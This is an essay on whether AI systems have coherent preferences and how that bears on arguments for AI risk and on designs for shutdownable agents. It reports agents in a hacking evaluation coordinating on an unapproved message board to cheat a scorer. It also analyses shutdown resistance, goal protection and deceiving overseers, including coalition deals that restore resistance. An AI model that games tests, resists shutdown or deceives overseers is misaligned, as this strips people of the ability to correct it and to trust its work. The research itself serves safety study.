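Some inconsistency may arise because a model switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose a model uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time each. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. Ngo's random ballots would produce the same cycle if three members with these rankings had equal shares of the vote.

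*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this idea on seven open models. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway car might kill. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders, under four wordings and with random labels.

Chawla and colleagues first checked whether the models satisfied strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a model that chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time should choose x over z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. All seven models violated the condition on every task, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. They conclude that no single ranking with random noise can explain the choices.

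That conclusion covers only noise that affects every item equally. Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes, and their formula can violate the condition, as can a preferential gap. In the table above, the model with a gap chooses the egg with a dollar over the egg 95% of the time and the egg over the album 50% of the time. Under the condition, it should then choose the egg with a dollar over the album at least 95% of the time, but it does so only 50% of the time.

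When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom to sacrifice, it picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete, each by a clear majority. Neither uneven noise around a single ranking nor random choice between unranked options would produce this cycle.

Chawla and colleagues then estimated how many rankings each model mixes, allowing up to five. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for human respondents. The method became less reliable in simulations with five rankings, so the highest figures are doubtful. A mixture often predicted choices between new pairs better than a single ranking did, especially for the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

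The most common ranking in the human answers to the moral dilemmas, with 59% of the weight, favoured children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favoured doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B followed a single ranking similar to the first on these dilemmas, but it mixed about three rankings when it judged jokes.

A model that uses several rankings does not necessarily have several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B also mixed rankings when it compared city populations. Two of them put Denver third among the 50 cities, and the one it used most often put Denver 41st. This inconsistency came from confusion about Denver's population rather than from conflicting values.

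Mixing rankings cannot explain all the inconsistency, since Gemma 4 31B violated the transitivity condition even on tasks where the method found only one ranking. Chawla and colleagues do not claim to have found separate mechanisms inside any model, and suggest looking for them in a model's reasoning or internal activity.

### Inconsistent errors on long tasks

A choice between two sentences takes a model very little work. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask what happens on longer tasks, and in particular whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time. They ran each question at least 30 times in most experiments and divided the error into two parts:

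Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. At 0% the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 100% its answers vary but average out to the correct one.

The tasks included science questions, real software bugs and questions about AI safety. Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models all became more incoherent on questions that needed longer reasoning or more actions. These questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but clearly more incoherent.

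Model size had mixed effects on the consistency of errors. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they stayed as inconsistent or became more so, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks improved more at finding the right destination than at moving steadily towards it.

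Averaging several attempts reduces the inconsistency. For example, if squared bias is 0.2 and variance is 0.6, variance makes up 75% of the error. Averaging 32 independent attempts cuts the variance to about 0.02, or 9% of the remaining error. An agent acting in the world often cannot do this, because it cannot undo its first attempt. When Hägele and colleagues let models reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

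Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The measure gives weaker support for this than its name suggests. The table applies its squared-error version, one of three they tried, to a question with four possible answers:

| How the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong answer | 2 | 0 | 0% |
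| A random guess each time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise a random wrong answer | 0.013 | 0.187 | 93% |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The last two models have almost the same score, although one fails at random and the other fails in exactly the same way each time. By this measure, an AI that did its job nine times in ten and cheated in one particular way the tenth time would be 90% incoherent. Both models also score higher than a model that only guesses.

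The measure also compares separate runs, so it cannot show whether a model pursues a goal within one run. If a model mixes several rankings, as Chawla and colleagues propose, it might competently pursue a different aim in each run. Its results would vary across runs, but anyone affected by a single run would still face a consistent agent.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tasks with a known correct result, which open-ended goals do not have. They also chose tasks where the training objective matched what the developers wanted. They worry that if the objective is wrong, bias would come to dominate as models improve, so they want more research on AIs that exploit badly specified rewards.

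### Voices within a chain of reasoning

Models that reason before answering often seem to argue with themselves. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models on 8,262 problems. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified passages where a model asked and answered its own questions, changed perspective or disagreed with itself. After adjustment for length, the share of responses in which the model asked and answered its own questions was about 34 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base.

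Gemini also divided the text among speakers and described each one's personality. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence about throwing hatred into a fire, Gemini labelled seven speakers, including one who proposed new phrases and another who objected to added meanings. To check the method, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from human debates. Gemini assigned 82% of the words to the right person in debates with two speakers and 69% in those with four. This shows that Gemini can separate speakers when they exist, but not that a single model's text has several speakers behind it.

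Disagreement seems to help the model find answers. Kim and colleagues found a feature inside a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 that activates on expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". They tested the model on puzzles that require combining numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Its accuracy was 27.1% normally, rose to 54.8% when they strengthened the feature, and fell to 23.8% when they pushed it the other way. Strengthening the feature also produced more disagreement and more checking of results.

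In another experiment, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. The model still began to question and contradict itself. This counts against the expectation that training for success will remove every internal conflict, since training may keep a conflict that helps the model catch its own mistakes.

The voices that Kim and colleagues found within single responses probably do not have lasting goals of their own. They all work on the same problem, and training rewards the whole response, so no voice gets a separate reward when the model adopts its suggestion. In Ngo's proposed auctions, by contrast, the subagent that wins control of a plan collects the plan's reward. Kim and colleagues did not test whether a voice would reappear in another conversation with the same aims.

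The rankings that Chawla and colleagues inferred recur across separate questions, but nobody has linked them to voices or to parts of a network. To look for something closer to a subagent, a researcher could check whether the same voice argues for the same ranking across many dilemmas. Strengthening that voice's internal features should then shift the model's choices towards its ranking, including on dilemmas not used to identify the voice.

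### Many agents on one message board

A system can also have parts that are clearly separate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evidence on how the agents worked together comes mainly from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to study the incident.

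About 1,200 agents were running in separate sandboxes, which should have kept them apart, but they communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. According to a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days working together on ways to make the scoring system accept their cheating.

The case shows that a group of agents can sustain a project that no single agent carries out. Kulveit counts a group as an agent if treating it as one helps to predict what it does. Someone who knew that the group was trying to fool the scorer could have predicted much of its behaviour without following any one member. So even if each run of a model is short or erratic, the system it belongs to may pursue one aim for days, because other agents can pick up the work and correct mistakes.

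The group was not a veto committee, however, because one agent's refusal to take part did not stop the others. A comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong quotes that agent, which judged the activity malicious. The group's behaviour depended on how many agents were willing to join.

The agents in the incident faced the same kind of test, and a way to fool the scorer was useful to all of them, so the incident also does not show that agents with different interests can form a stable coalition. Cooperation is much easier when one member's success doesn't leave the others worse off. Alice and Bob each wanted the cake, and one of them had to accept losing it after the coin had landed.

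The investigation was also limited in that the researchers worked on OpenAI's premises and OpenAI could redact their report. They state that, except where marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Another comment on LessWrong said the terms of access were too restrictive for the investigation to count as fully independent.

The agents' messages could still provide better evidence about coalitions. If some agents wanted to stop or try a different method, the messages might show whether they bargained and whether those who lost the argument followed the group's decision. A controlled experiment could go further by giving agents conflicting goals and letting them make agreements that one side would later have a reason to break.

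## Which arguments for AI risk depend on expected utility maximisation

The AI systems researchers have tested are only roughly consistent, and some of their inconsistency may last. How much that matters depends on which arguments for AI risk require the AI to have a single scale of value. Much of the case rests on five predictions: that advanced AI will gather resources, resist being shut down, protect its goals, bring about extreme outcomes if its goal is slightly wrong, and deceive its overseers. Each prediction depends on its own premise about what kind of agent the AI is.

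We can compare the premises by giving the same choices to a maximiser, a veto committee, a coalition whose members can make deals, and a single agent with preferential gaps that plans ahead as Petersen's does. A pair of scores such as (5, 5) gives the value of an outcome to each of two members, or under each of two utility functions. All the examples with such scores are our own.

### Resource-seeking

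The usual argument that agents will seek resources is the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. It applies only if the agent prefers more resources to fewer and considers the difference worth what it must give up to get them.

Resource-seeking doesn't depend on having a single scale of value. Suppose a committee at (5, 5) can gain resources worth (8, 7). The committee takes them because no member objects. The agent with preferential gaps also takes them, because both of its utility functions favour the gain. A maximiser does the same, whatever weight it gives to each score.

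The committee and the maximiser can still differ in how much risk they will accept. Suppose that trying to get the resources might fail, and that failure would leave the committee at (0, 0). The first member will accept a chance of failure of up to 37.5%, and the second will accept only about 29%. A maximiser with equal weights will accept up to 33%. The committee will accept no more risk than its second member does, though it would be just as slow to abandon a risky plan already under way.

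A coalition may turn down resources even when acquiring them carries no risk of failure. Suppose a randomly chosen member of a two-member coalition would decide how to use the resources, giving the members utilities of (9, 0) or (0, 9). Each member expects 4.5, which is less than the 5 they get without the resources, so both would rather leave them alone. Members who don't trust each other with power have a reason not to acquire it, unless they can first agree on how to share it.

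The most general proof about power-seeking covers only maximisers. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events. The agent's power is the range of lotteries over final outcomes that it can bring about. He then draws its utility function at random, assuming only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no utility function is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. He proves two main results:

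- If one situation offers every lottery that another offers, and some more besides, the agent is more likely to choose it.
- If one situation extends the range of the other in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept some small risk to get there.

With slight idealisation, the first result applies to survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, and a surviving agent could usually get that same lottery by doing nothing. The second result is a closer fit for general-purpose resources such as money and computing power.

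That second result also holds for most committees. When a situation widens the range of available lotteries in every direction, the committee can take any lottery from the smaller range and shift a little probability from one outcome to another. If all the members prefer one outcome to another, shifting probability towards the better one benefits every member. Provided the members can commit to using the power in that way, the result fails only if their interests are so opposed that no shift would help them all.

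Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what such random agents will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is content with every outcome except one will take the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome will take the second, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3. We can't say which option gives more power in a useful sense without knowing something about the agent's goals.

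The difficulty shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other situation has a higher expected utility for a maximiser. An AI with a good chance of getting close to absolute power would be inclined to seek it under most goals, unless its prospects were already good or the attempt had serious downsides. Tarsney thinks the result may predict relatively little in a world of many rivals, where no agent can hope for that much power and seeking power is very risky.

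His conclusion is more favourable to the risk argument than that of the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns a random value to each way the world might turn out. The values are independent, so knowing how much she likes one world doesn't help us predict how much she likes another. If Sia faces a single choice between two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one, even if one would leave her rich.

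With more than two acts, Sia's choices are biased towards leaving less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a single known world, and each of two others leads to one of four worlds with equal probability. If the values she gives to worlds follow a normal distribution, Sia chooses the certain act about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. Averaging over four worlds pulls the expected utility of the uncertain acts towards the middle, so the certain act is more often the best of the three (and more often the worst). When Sia faces a series of choices, Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave her more choices later. He does not find a bias towards survival or resources as such.

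Independent values are a poor description of most goals. An AI that wants to cure a disease will place a high value on thousands of similar worlds in which it succeeds, and money would help it reach many of them. Gallow's stronger point is that something useful may not be worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is not likely to try to become one, because he values his time more and might fail. Throughout, he assumes that Sia maximises expected utility, so his doubts would apply even if the coherence argument were sound.

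What counts as a useful means is also less clear for an agent with several scales. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that these arguments need an account of what it is to promote a goal. If some resource would take our committee from (5, 5) to (9, 4), it would promote one member's goal and set back the other's, so the committee leaves it alone.

### Resistance to shutdown

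An AI has a reason to resist shutdown if it ranks running above being off. Suppose instead that the AI chooses like a committee of two members, each of whom can veto a change from the default. Running is worth 5 to both members, while being off is worth 0 to the first and 6 to the second. The first member vetoes a shutdown if running is the default, and the second vetoes a restart if being off is the default. The AI therefore stays in whichever state is the default, although the committee ranks neither state above the other.

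A maximiser that gives the first score more than a sixth of the weight prefers running and will accept some loss to stay on. One that gives it less will accept some loss to be off. The agent with preferential gaps will not accept a loss for either outcome. This is the clearest case in which dropping the single scale changes the prediction.

Two committees with identical members can respond to shutdown in opposite ways if they have different defaults. Suppose the AI is running and a person is about to press the off switch. Stopping the person would lower each member's score by half a point, to (4.5, 4.5). If the default is the present state, the first member can object to the shutdown and demand that the committee stop the person. If the default is whatever happens when the committee does nothing, the shutdown goes ahead, because the second member vetoes stopping the person.

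Deals between the members can bring the resistance back. If the first member can transfer 1.5 points to the second, running becomes worth (3.5, 6.5), which both prefer to (0, 6), so they agree to defend the switch and share the burden of doing so. Soares's argument that capable subagents will find such deals therefore counts against relying on disagreement between them to keep an AI from resisting.

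The members also have to disagree about whether running is better than being off. If being off were worth (0, 4), both members would prefer running, and a committee would resist being switched off as readily as a maximiser would. Most goals that require the AI to do something give whoever holds them a reason to keep it on. Designers could deliberately try to create a preferential gap between running and being off, an approach motivated by Thornley's theorems on shutdown.

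Another way to weaken the standard assumption is to keep the single scale but drop the maximising. Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli did this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In their main illustration, Pac-Man can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Of the six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, two make death the best outcome and four make one of the fruits best.

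The same tendency appears under many other rules, such as that of a satisficer, which picks at random from the outcomes above some threshold. With a threshold of 3, it is certain to survive in two of the six cases and has an even chance in the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for an agent that usually picks better options, for one that picks at random from the top fraction of options, and even for one that minimises utility.

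These rules are all retargetable. Whenever a rule selects death, swapping the utilities of death and a fruit makes it select survival. If every setting that leads to death has n distinct swaps like this, at least n times as many settings favour survival as favour death. In the Pac-Man case, n is 2.

This is a claim about the number of possible settings, not about which of them training will produce. A program that ignores utilities and picks an outcome at random also survives two times in three, because two of the three outcomes involve survival, but nobody would expect it to act to preserve itself. The result is more worrying for systems that can find and carry out complicated plans. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early learning algorithm could not get out of the first room, so no change of reward could make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are easier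 to retarget because they can reach more outcomes.

Every decision rule listed in "Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" scores each option by one expected utility. The paper's result can fail for a veto committee, which keeps a fixed default unless all its members prefer the same alternative. Suppose the default is Pac-Man's death, and two members each rank the three outcomes (death and two fruits) at random. Both members prefer the same fruit to death in only 14 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings. In the other 22 the committee lets Pac-Man die, although a single maximiser would do so only a third of the time. If the two members have exactly opposite rankings, no relabelling of the outcomes will move the committee from its default, so it is not retargetable.

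### Protection of goals

Omohundro's prediction that an AI will protect its goals assumes that it judges any change by the goals it has now. Gallow supports this prediction by finding that even randomly chosen desires produce a bias towards keeping them. In some cases, though, an agent has to accept a change, for example if it wants only to press a button and pressing the button will change what it wants.

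*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the prediction that agents will preserve their goals, even for ideal agents. It argues that abandoning a goal is not a mistake about means and ends, because doing so does not neglect the means to any goal the agent still has. This may be right as a claim about rationality, but it offers little reassurance about an AI that expects to be retrained, because that AI would decide whether to prevent the retraining while it still has its current goals.

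Preferential gaps would make an AI easier to correct. Suppose an AI has two utility functions, and by their present standards it expects to score (5, 5) if it keeps its goals and (7, 3) if it is retrained. It has no preference between the two outcomes, so it won't spend anything to prevent the retraining. It will resist only if both functions count the change as a loss, as with (4, 4). A veto committee will be more rigid when it is the one proposing the change, because any member that expects to lose by the change can block it.

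Members of a coalition have a reason to protect their influence as well as their goals, but they may still welcome some changes to those goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an advanced AI might change its own utility function to become better at bargaining, keeping promises and resisting blackmail. The change would influence others only if they could observe at least part of that function. Miller and his colleagues suggest that different AIs might even end up with nearly the same utility function in a very competitive environment. A maximiser that made such a change would be changing its goal to serve its original goal.

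Critics of the coherence argument have noticed that goal protection can also give an AI a reason to remain inconsistent. Suppose an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is designing its successor. A successor without this cycle must lack one of those preferences. If it instead prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A, a trade that leaves it worse off by its designer's standards. An AI that protects its goals might therefore give its successor the same cyclic preferences.

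### Extreme outcomes from a slightly wrong goal

One argument for AI risk is that an AI will sacrifice everything its goal leaves out. Suppose 40 units of material go to one project, 40 to another and 20 to human needs. A maximiser that values the first project at 1.01 per unit and the second at 1 will put all 100 units into the first. A committee with one member for each project will not move material between the projects, because one member would lose. But it will take the 20 units that people use and divide them between the projects, because both members gain. So the committee protects anything a member values, but it sacrifices everything else, as the maximiser does.

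An expected utility maximiser can also divide its resources between the projects if each further unit matters less than the last, as with Alice and Bob's ten cakes. Neither kind of agent has a reason to leave humans their share unless its goals give it one.

Advocates of the risk argument also need to show that the AI would find power worth what it would have to give up. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, separates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents have several goals and are not always willing to sacrifice all the others for one. To predict catastrophe, we would have to show that an AI cares so little about the consequences that it finds disempowering humanity an acceptable sacrifice.

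Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power does not have to destroy its competitors, because it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. The weight needed depends on how many resources those people require. Suppose humans need 1% of all resources to live well. A maximiser that values their survival as much as 2% of all resources will leave them that 1%, but one that values it at 0.5% will not.

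Bargaining inside a coalition could let a small amount of concern for humans secure them a guaranteed share of resources. Suppose a coalition settles its plans by random ballot, and a human-friendly member holds 2% of the votes. The other members expect to control 98% of the resources. If they promise humans 1% in exchange for that member's votes, they are sure of 99%, so everyone in the coalition gains. Ngo hopes for this kind of restraint, in which internal bargaining might hold back extreme goals and any human-friendly parts would have a say. With only 0.5% of the votes, the member could not get the same promise, because the others would already expect 99.5% without a deal.

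Critics answer that a coalition may exclude humans entirely. Bargaining protects its participants, and models of coalitional agency don't require any of them to care about people. Ngo's example of a coalition, the United States, began with an agreement between states that protected slavery, and enslaved people had no vote on it. An AI whose parts all value different things could reach an agreement that is stable and fair to those parts but harms humanity. Whether bargaining makes an AI safer depends on whether training produces a part that cares about people and whether the other parts can later break their promises to it.

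### Deception

An AI has a reason to deceive its overseers if it has goals that extend beyond the present conversation or test and expects honesty to interfere with those goals. It must also understand what the overseers will do with what they learn. An AI can meet these conditions without being able to rank every pair of outcomes.

Suppose an honest answer would lead to retraining worth (3, 6), and a false one would lead to an outcome worth (6, 4). A maximiser that weights the two values equally lies, because the false answer gives a total of 10 and the honest one gives 9. A committee that answers truthfully by default does not lie, because its second member objects. But if concealment has become the default, the first member can block a confession. The agent with preferential gaps ranks neither answer above the other, so it won't sacrifice anything to hide the truth, but it may still give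 the false answer if doing so requires no sacrifice.

Disagreement also makes secrets harder to keep if each member can speak to the overseers. If ten members each have an independent 10% chance of revealing a plan, the chance that it stays secret is about 35%. This protection disappears if all of them benefit from concealment. The agents in the Hugging Face incident could work together without a common utility function because enough of them shared one aim.

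Across the five predictions, the differences between the agents come out as follows.

| Prediction | What it needs | Maximiser | Veto committee | Agent with preferential gaps | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers resources | More means are worth their price | Holds for most goals | Holds if no member loses | Holds if every utility function favours it | Can fail if members fear each other |
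| Resists shutdown | Running ranks above being off | Holds for most goals that require action | The default decides, unless members agree | Fails across a gap | Returns if members can strike a deal |
| Protects its goals | It judges changes by its present goals | Usually holds | Any member that would lose can block a change it is asked to approve | Holds only against changes that every function counts as a loss | Members protect their influence, but may trade |
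| Reaches extreme outcomes | It gives little or no weight to what its goal leaves out | Holds if the price of restraint is too high | Holds for whatever no member values | Holds for whatever no function values | Depends on who has a say |
| Deceives overseers | Concealment serves its later goals | Holds | The default decides, unless members agree | Holds if every function favours it | Holds where enough members benefit |

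### Starting from competence

In every row, the result depends on what the agent or its members want. Shah's objection, that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function, likewise implies that even a proven maximiser is dangerous only if it has certain goals. This suggests an argument based on competence instead of coherence. Developers want AI that completes long and difficult tasks despite obstacles. Some of these obstacles will be human decisions, such as a refused permission or an order to stop. An AI that has learned to get past obstacles in general may get past these too.

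This argument doesn't need the AI to be free of exploitable preferences. Tarsney assumes expected utility maximisation in his proofs, but he doubts that optimisation will remove every other kind of agent. One reason for doubt is that the effort of repairing preferences could go into better forecasts instead, and a swindler can still cheat a perfectly coherent agent by lying to it. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. For example, two of three directors may prefer X to Y, a different pair Y to Z, and a third pair Z to X. Companies with such boards still raise money, buy competitors and fight off takeovers.

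What the argument loses is generality. If coherence had led from intelligence alone to a single-minded maximiser, it would have applied to every advanced AI, however people trained it. An argument from competence has to establish three further things about the particular system:

- Its goals concern what happens in the world over a long period.
- Seizing or keeping control would help with them by more than it costs.
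- Nothing else it cares about, such as honesty or obedience, is strong enough to stop it.

Tarsney's proofs bear on the second point, but he does not claim that training will give real AI systems anything like randomly chosen goals. He also notes that an AI might be averse to seeking power. If we know nothing about its goals, it is just as likely to be attracted to power, but developers can try to train it to be averse. Whether they succeed depends on their training methods, so it can't be settled by theorems about ideal agents.

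The length and scope of the task also matter. Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It has no use for advanced technology or a hoard of resources, since acquiring them would only delay the delivery. An AI told to keep a company ahead of its rivals for the next twenty years would have a use for both, and for staying switched on, even if it could not rank many of the outcomes it might bring about.

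## Designs for AI that accepts shutdown, built on incomplete preferences or subagents

Developers may not be able to rule out goals that give an AI a reason to stay switched on, but they might still build it so that it lets people switch it off. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, sets three requirements for such an agent:

- It shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button.
- It does not try to prevent or cause the press.
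- The rest of the time, it pursues its goals competently.

A program that sits idle until someone presses the button is perfectly safe, so the difficulty lies in getting useful work as well.

### When an agent will interfere with its button

Thornley starts with an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press. He proves that if the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it will reliably try to cause one. The proof assumes that the agent:

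- has transitive preferences that do not depend on which other options are available
- thinks at least one step ahead
- does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows
- is indifferent to shifts of probability between outcomes it values equally
- wants a better chance of whatever it prefers

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates this theorem and examines whether it supports the view that shutdown will be catastrophically difficult. The theorem can't establish that by itself, because it covers any attempt that lowers the chance of the shutdown button being pressed, even from 50% to 49%, and doesn't show whether the attempt would harm anyone.

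An agent could escape this result by having no preference about the button, but Thornley also proves that an agent with complete preferences can rarely do so. Suppose an AI discovers facts and has either a short or a long life, depending on when someone shuts it down. It can discover 0 to 5 facts in either, and it prefers more facts to fewer when the lives are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the AI's preferences are complete, it can be indifferent between a given short life and at most one long life, because it ranks the long ones by how many facts it discovers. So it lacks a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs.

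Even in those 6 pairs, a small change to either life can end the AI's indifference to the press. It might value 3 facts in a short life exactly as much as 2 in a long one. If the long life offers one more fact, the AI will try to prevent the press, and if it offers one fewer, the AI will try to cause it.

An older idea, utility indifference, aims to make the agent indifferent to shutdown by compensating it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version, in which an agent that shuts down receives the reward it would have expected from carrying on, as estimated once it reaches the button. Suppose a robot expects 10 points if it takes a corridor with a button and 12 if it takes one without. The compensation for a press is 10 points, so the robot would be indifferent to a press once it was in the first corridor, but it will choose the corridor without a button.

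Thornley's third theorem shows that the more patient an agent with complete preferences is, the more it will give up to control the shutdown button. A useful agent has to be patient enough to give up something now for more later. For example, the fact-finder should prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today. If it also does not care about surviving an extra day in which it would discover nothing, it will give up all 50 of today's facts to prevent a shutdown tonight, provided this lets it discover 101 tomorrow.

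Developers could also train an agent to dislike tampering with the shutdown button. Thornley doubts they could be sure the dislike was general or strong enough. An agent that has learned not to block one person's path to the button might still make a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* instead models shutdown as a game in which an AI assists a person. The person sends a message that includes an instruction about whether to shut down, and whenever the message asks for shutdown, blocking shutdown must be a dominated choice for the AI. This approach assumes the AI's purpose is to assist the person, whereas Thornley wants a safeguard that works even if training has given the AI a bad goal.

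### Preferences only between lives of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes dropping completeness. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is roughly everything that happens and everything the agent does until it shuts down. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but no preference between any two of different lengths.

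A fact-finder trained this way would have no preference in any of the 36 pairs. A million dollars might create a preference between the egg and the album, but no improvement to either option would create one in any of those pairs. The agent's lives therefore fall into separate classes by length, as Petersen's limit on narrowing requires.

For Thornley, an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. In response to the worry that such an agent would also choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it, Thornley argues that a competent agent is never certain when shutdown will come. Whatever it does, every length of time before shutdown has some probability, so its actions only make some lengths more likely than others.

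He then argues in four steps that the agent will allow shutdown:

1. If the agent has no preference between lives of different lengths, it will have preferences only between lotteries that have the same possible lengths. This step needs three further conditions, including Negative Dominance, the principle that conflicts with independence.
2. A competent agent will not pay to shift probability between things it does not rank. For example, someone who has no preference between the flavours on an ice-cream wheel will not bribe the seller to bias the spin.
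3. The agent is therefore neutral, meaning that it never pays to shift probability between lengths.
4. Resisting shutdown almost always costs something, such as time, energy or computing power, so a neutral agent does not resist.

His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and can shut down after one step or two. Resisting makes the longer life much more likely but costs a paperclip at the start:

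| Action | Paperclips if its life is short | Paperclips if its life is long | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether its life is short or long, so it allows shutdown. This works even though the agent has a bad goal, so Thornley sees the design as a backup in case developers fail to give an AI good goals. He also thinks it will be easier to train, because a lack of preference between lengths of life is much simpler than a full account of what people want.

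### What a neutral agent will and won't do

Neutrality alone leaves many choices undecided. Suppose an agent wants to increase its user's bank balance. It can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option earns more if the agent is shut down before the next step, and the second earns more otherwise.

To settle such cases, Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences between lotteries of any single length satisfy the usual four axioms, and adds some weaker conditions on how it compares the rest. He then proves that it will choose X over Y whenever

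Σ u(X, given length l) > Σ u(Y, given length l)

where both sums run over the possible lengths. An expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length under the action in question. Thornley's agent leaves those probabilities out, so it behaves as if nothing it did could change when shutdown came. It chooses to wait for the $3, because waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2.

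Developers set how much each length counts in the sum by training the agent to be indifferent between particular lotteries. If short lengths counted more than twice as much as long ones, the agent would take the dollar. A useful agent therefore needs weights that make it act as though early shutdown is unlikely.

Ignoring the chance of shutdown can make the agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, the agent can earn $1 by working or steal $2. Stealing carries a 99% chance of early shutdown, and working carries a 1% chance. If the agent avoids early shutdown, it earns another $100 whether it worked or stole. Working gives the user $100 on average, and stealing gives about $3. But the neutral agent steals, because stealing yields a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late.

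Thornley accepts this as a drawback and replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law. That helps if they discover the theft and can recover from the first reckless act.

The agent can still protect itself from other harm. Shutdown means receiving a particular signal, so a robot hit by a car has not shut down in this sense. Suppose the signal will come at step 5 whatever the robot does. Crossing a busy road gives it an even chance of 4 points or none, which averages 2, while waiting for a gap gives it 3 for certain, so a neutral robot waits.

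### Training agents to vary when they shut down

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reliably produce this randomness, because an agent that can always tell what situation it is in can earn as much reward without randomness as with it. Thornley and his colleagues use a reward called DReST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent plays a series of rounds and earns less when it repeats a trajectory length it has already chosen. It can't observe or remember its earlier choices.

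In a simplified example with two rounds, a good performance earns 1 point, and choosing the same length of life twice halves the second reward. An agent that always chooses a short life earns 1.5 points. One that chooses at random earns 1.75 on average, because it repeats itself half the time. An agent that remembered its first choice could earn 2 by alternating, so the training has to hide earlier rounds from the agent.

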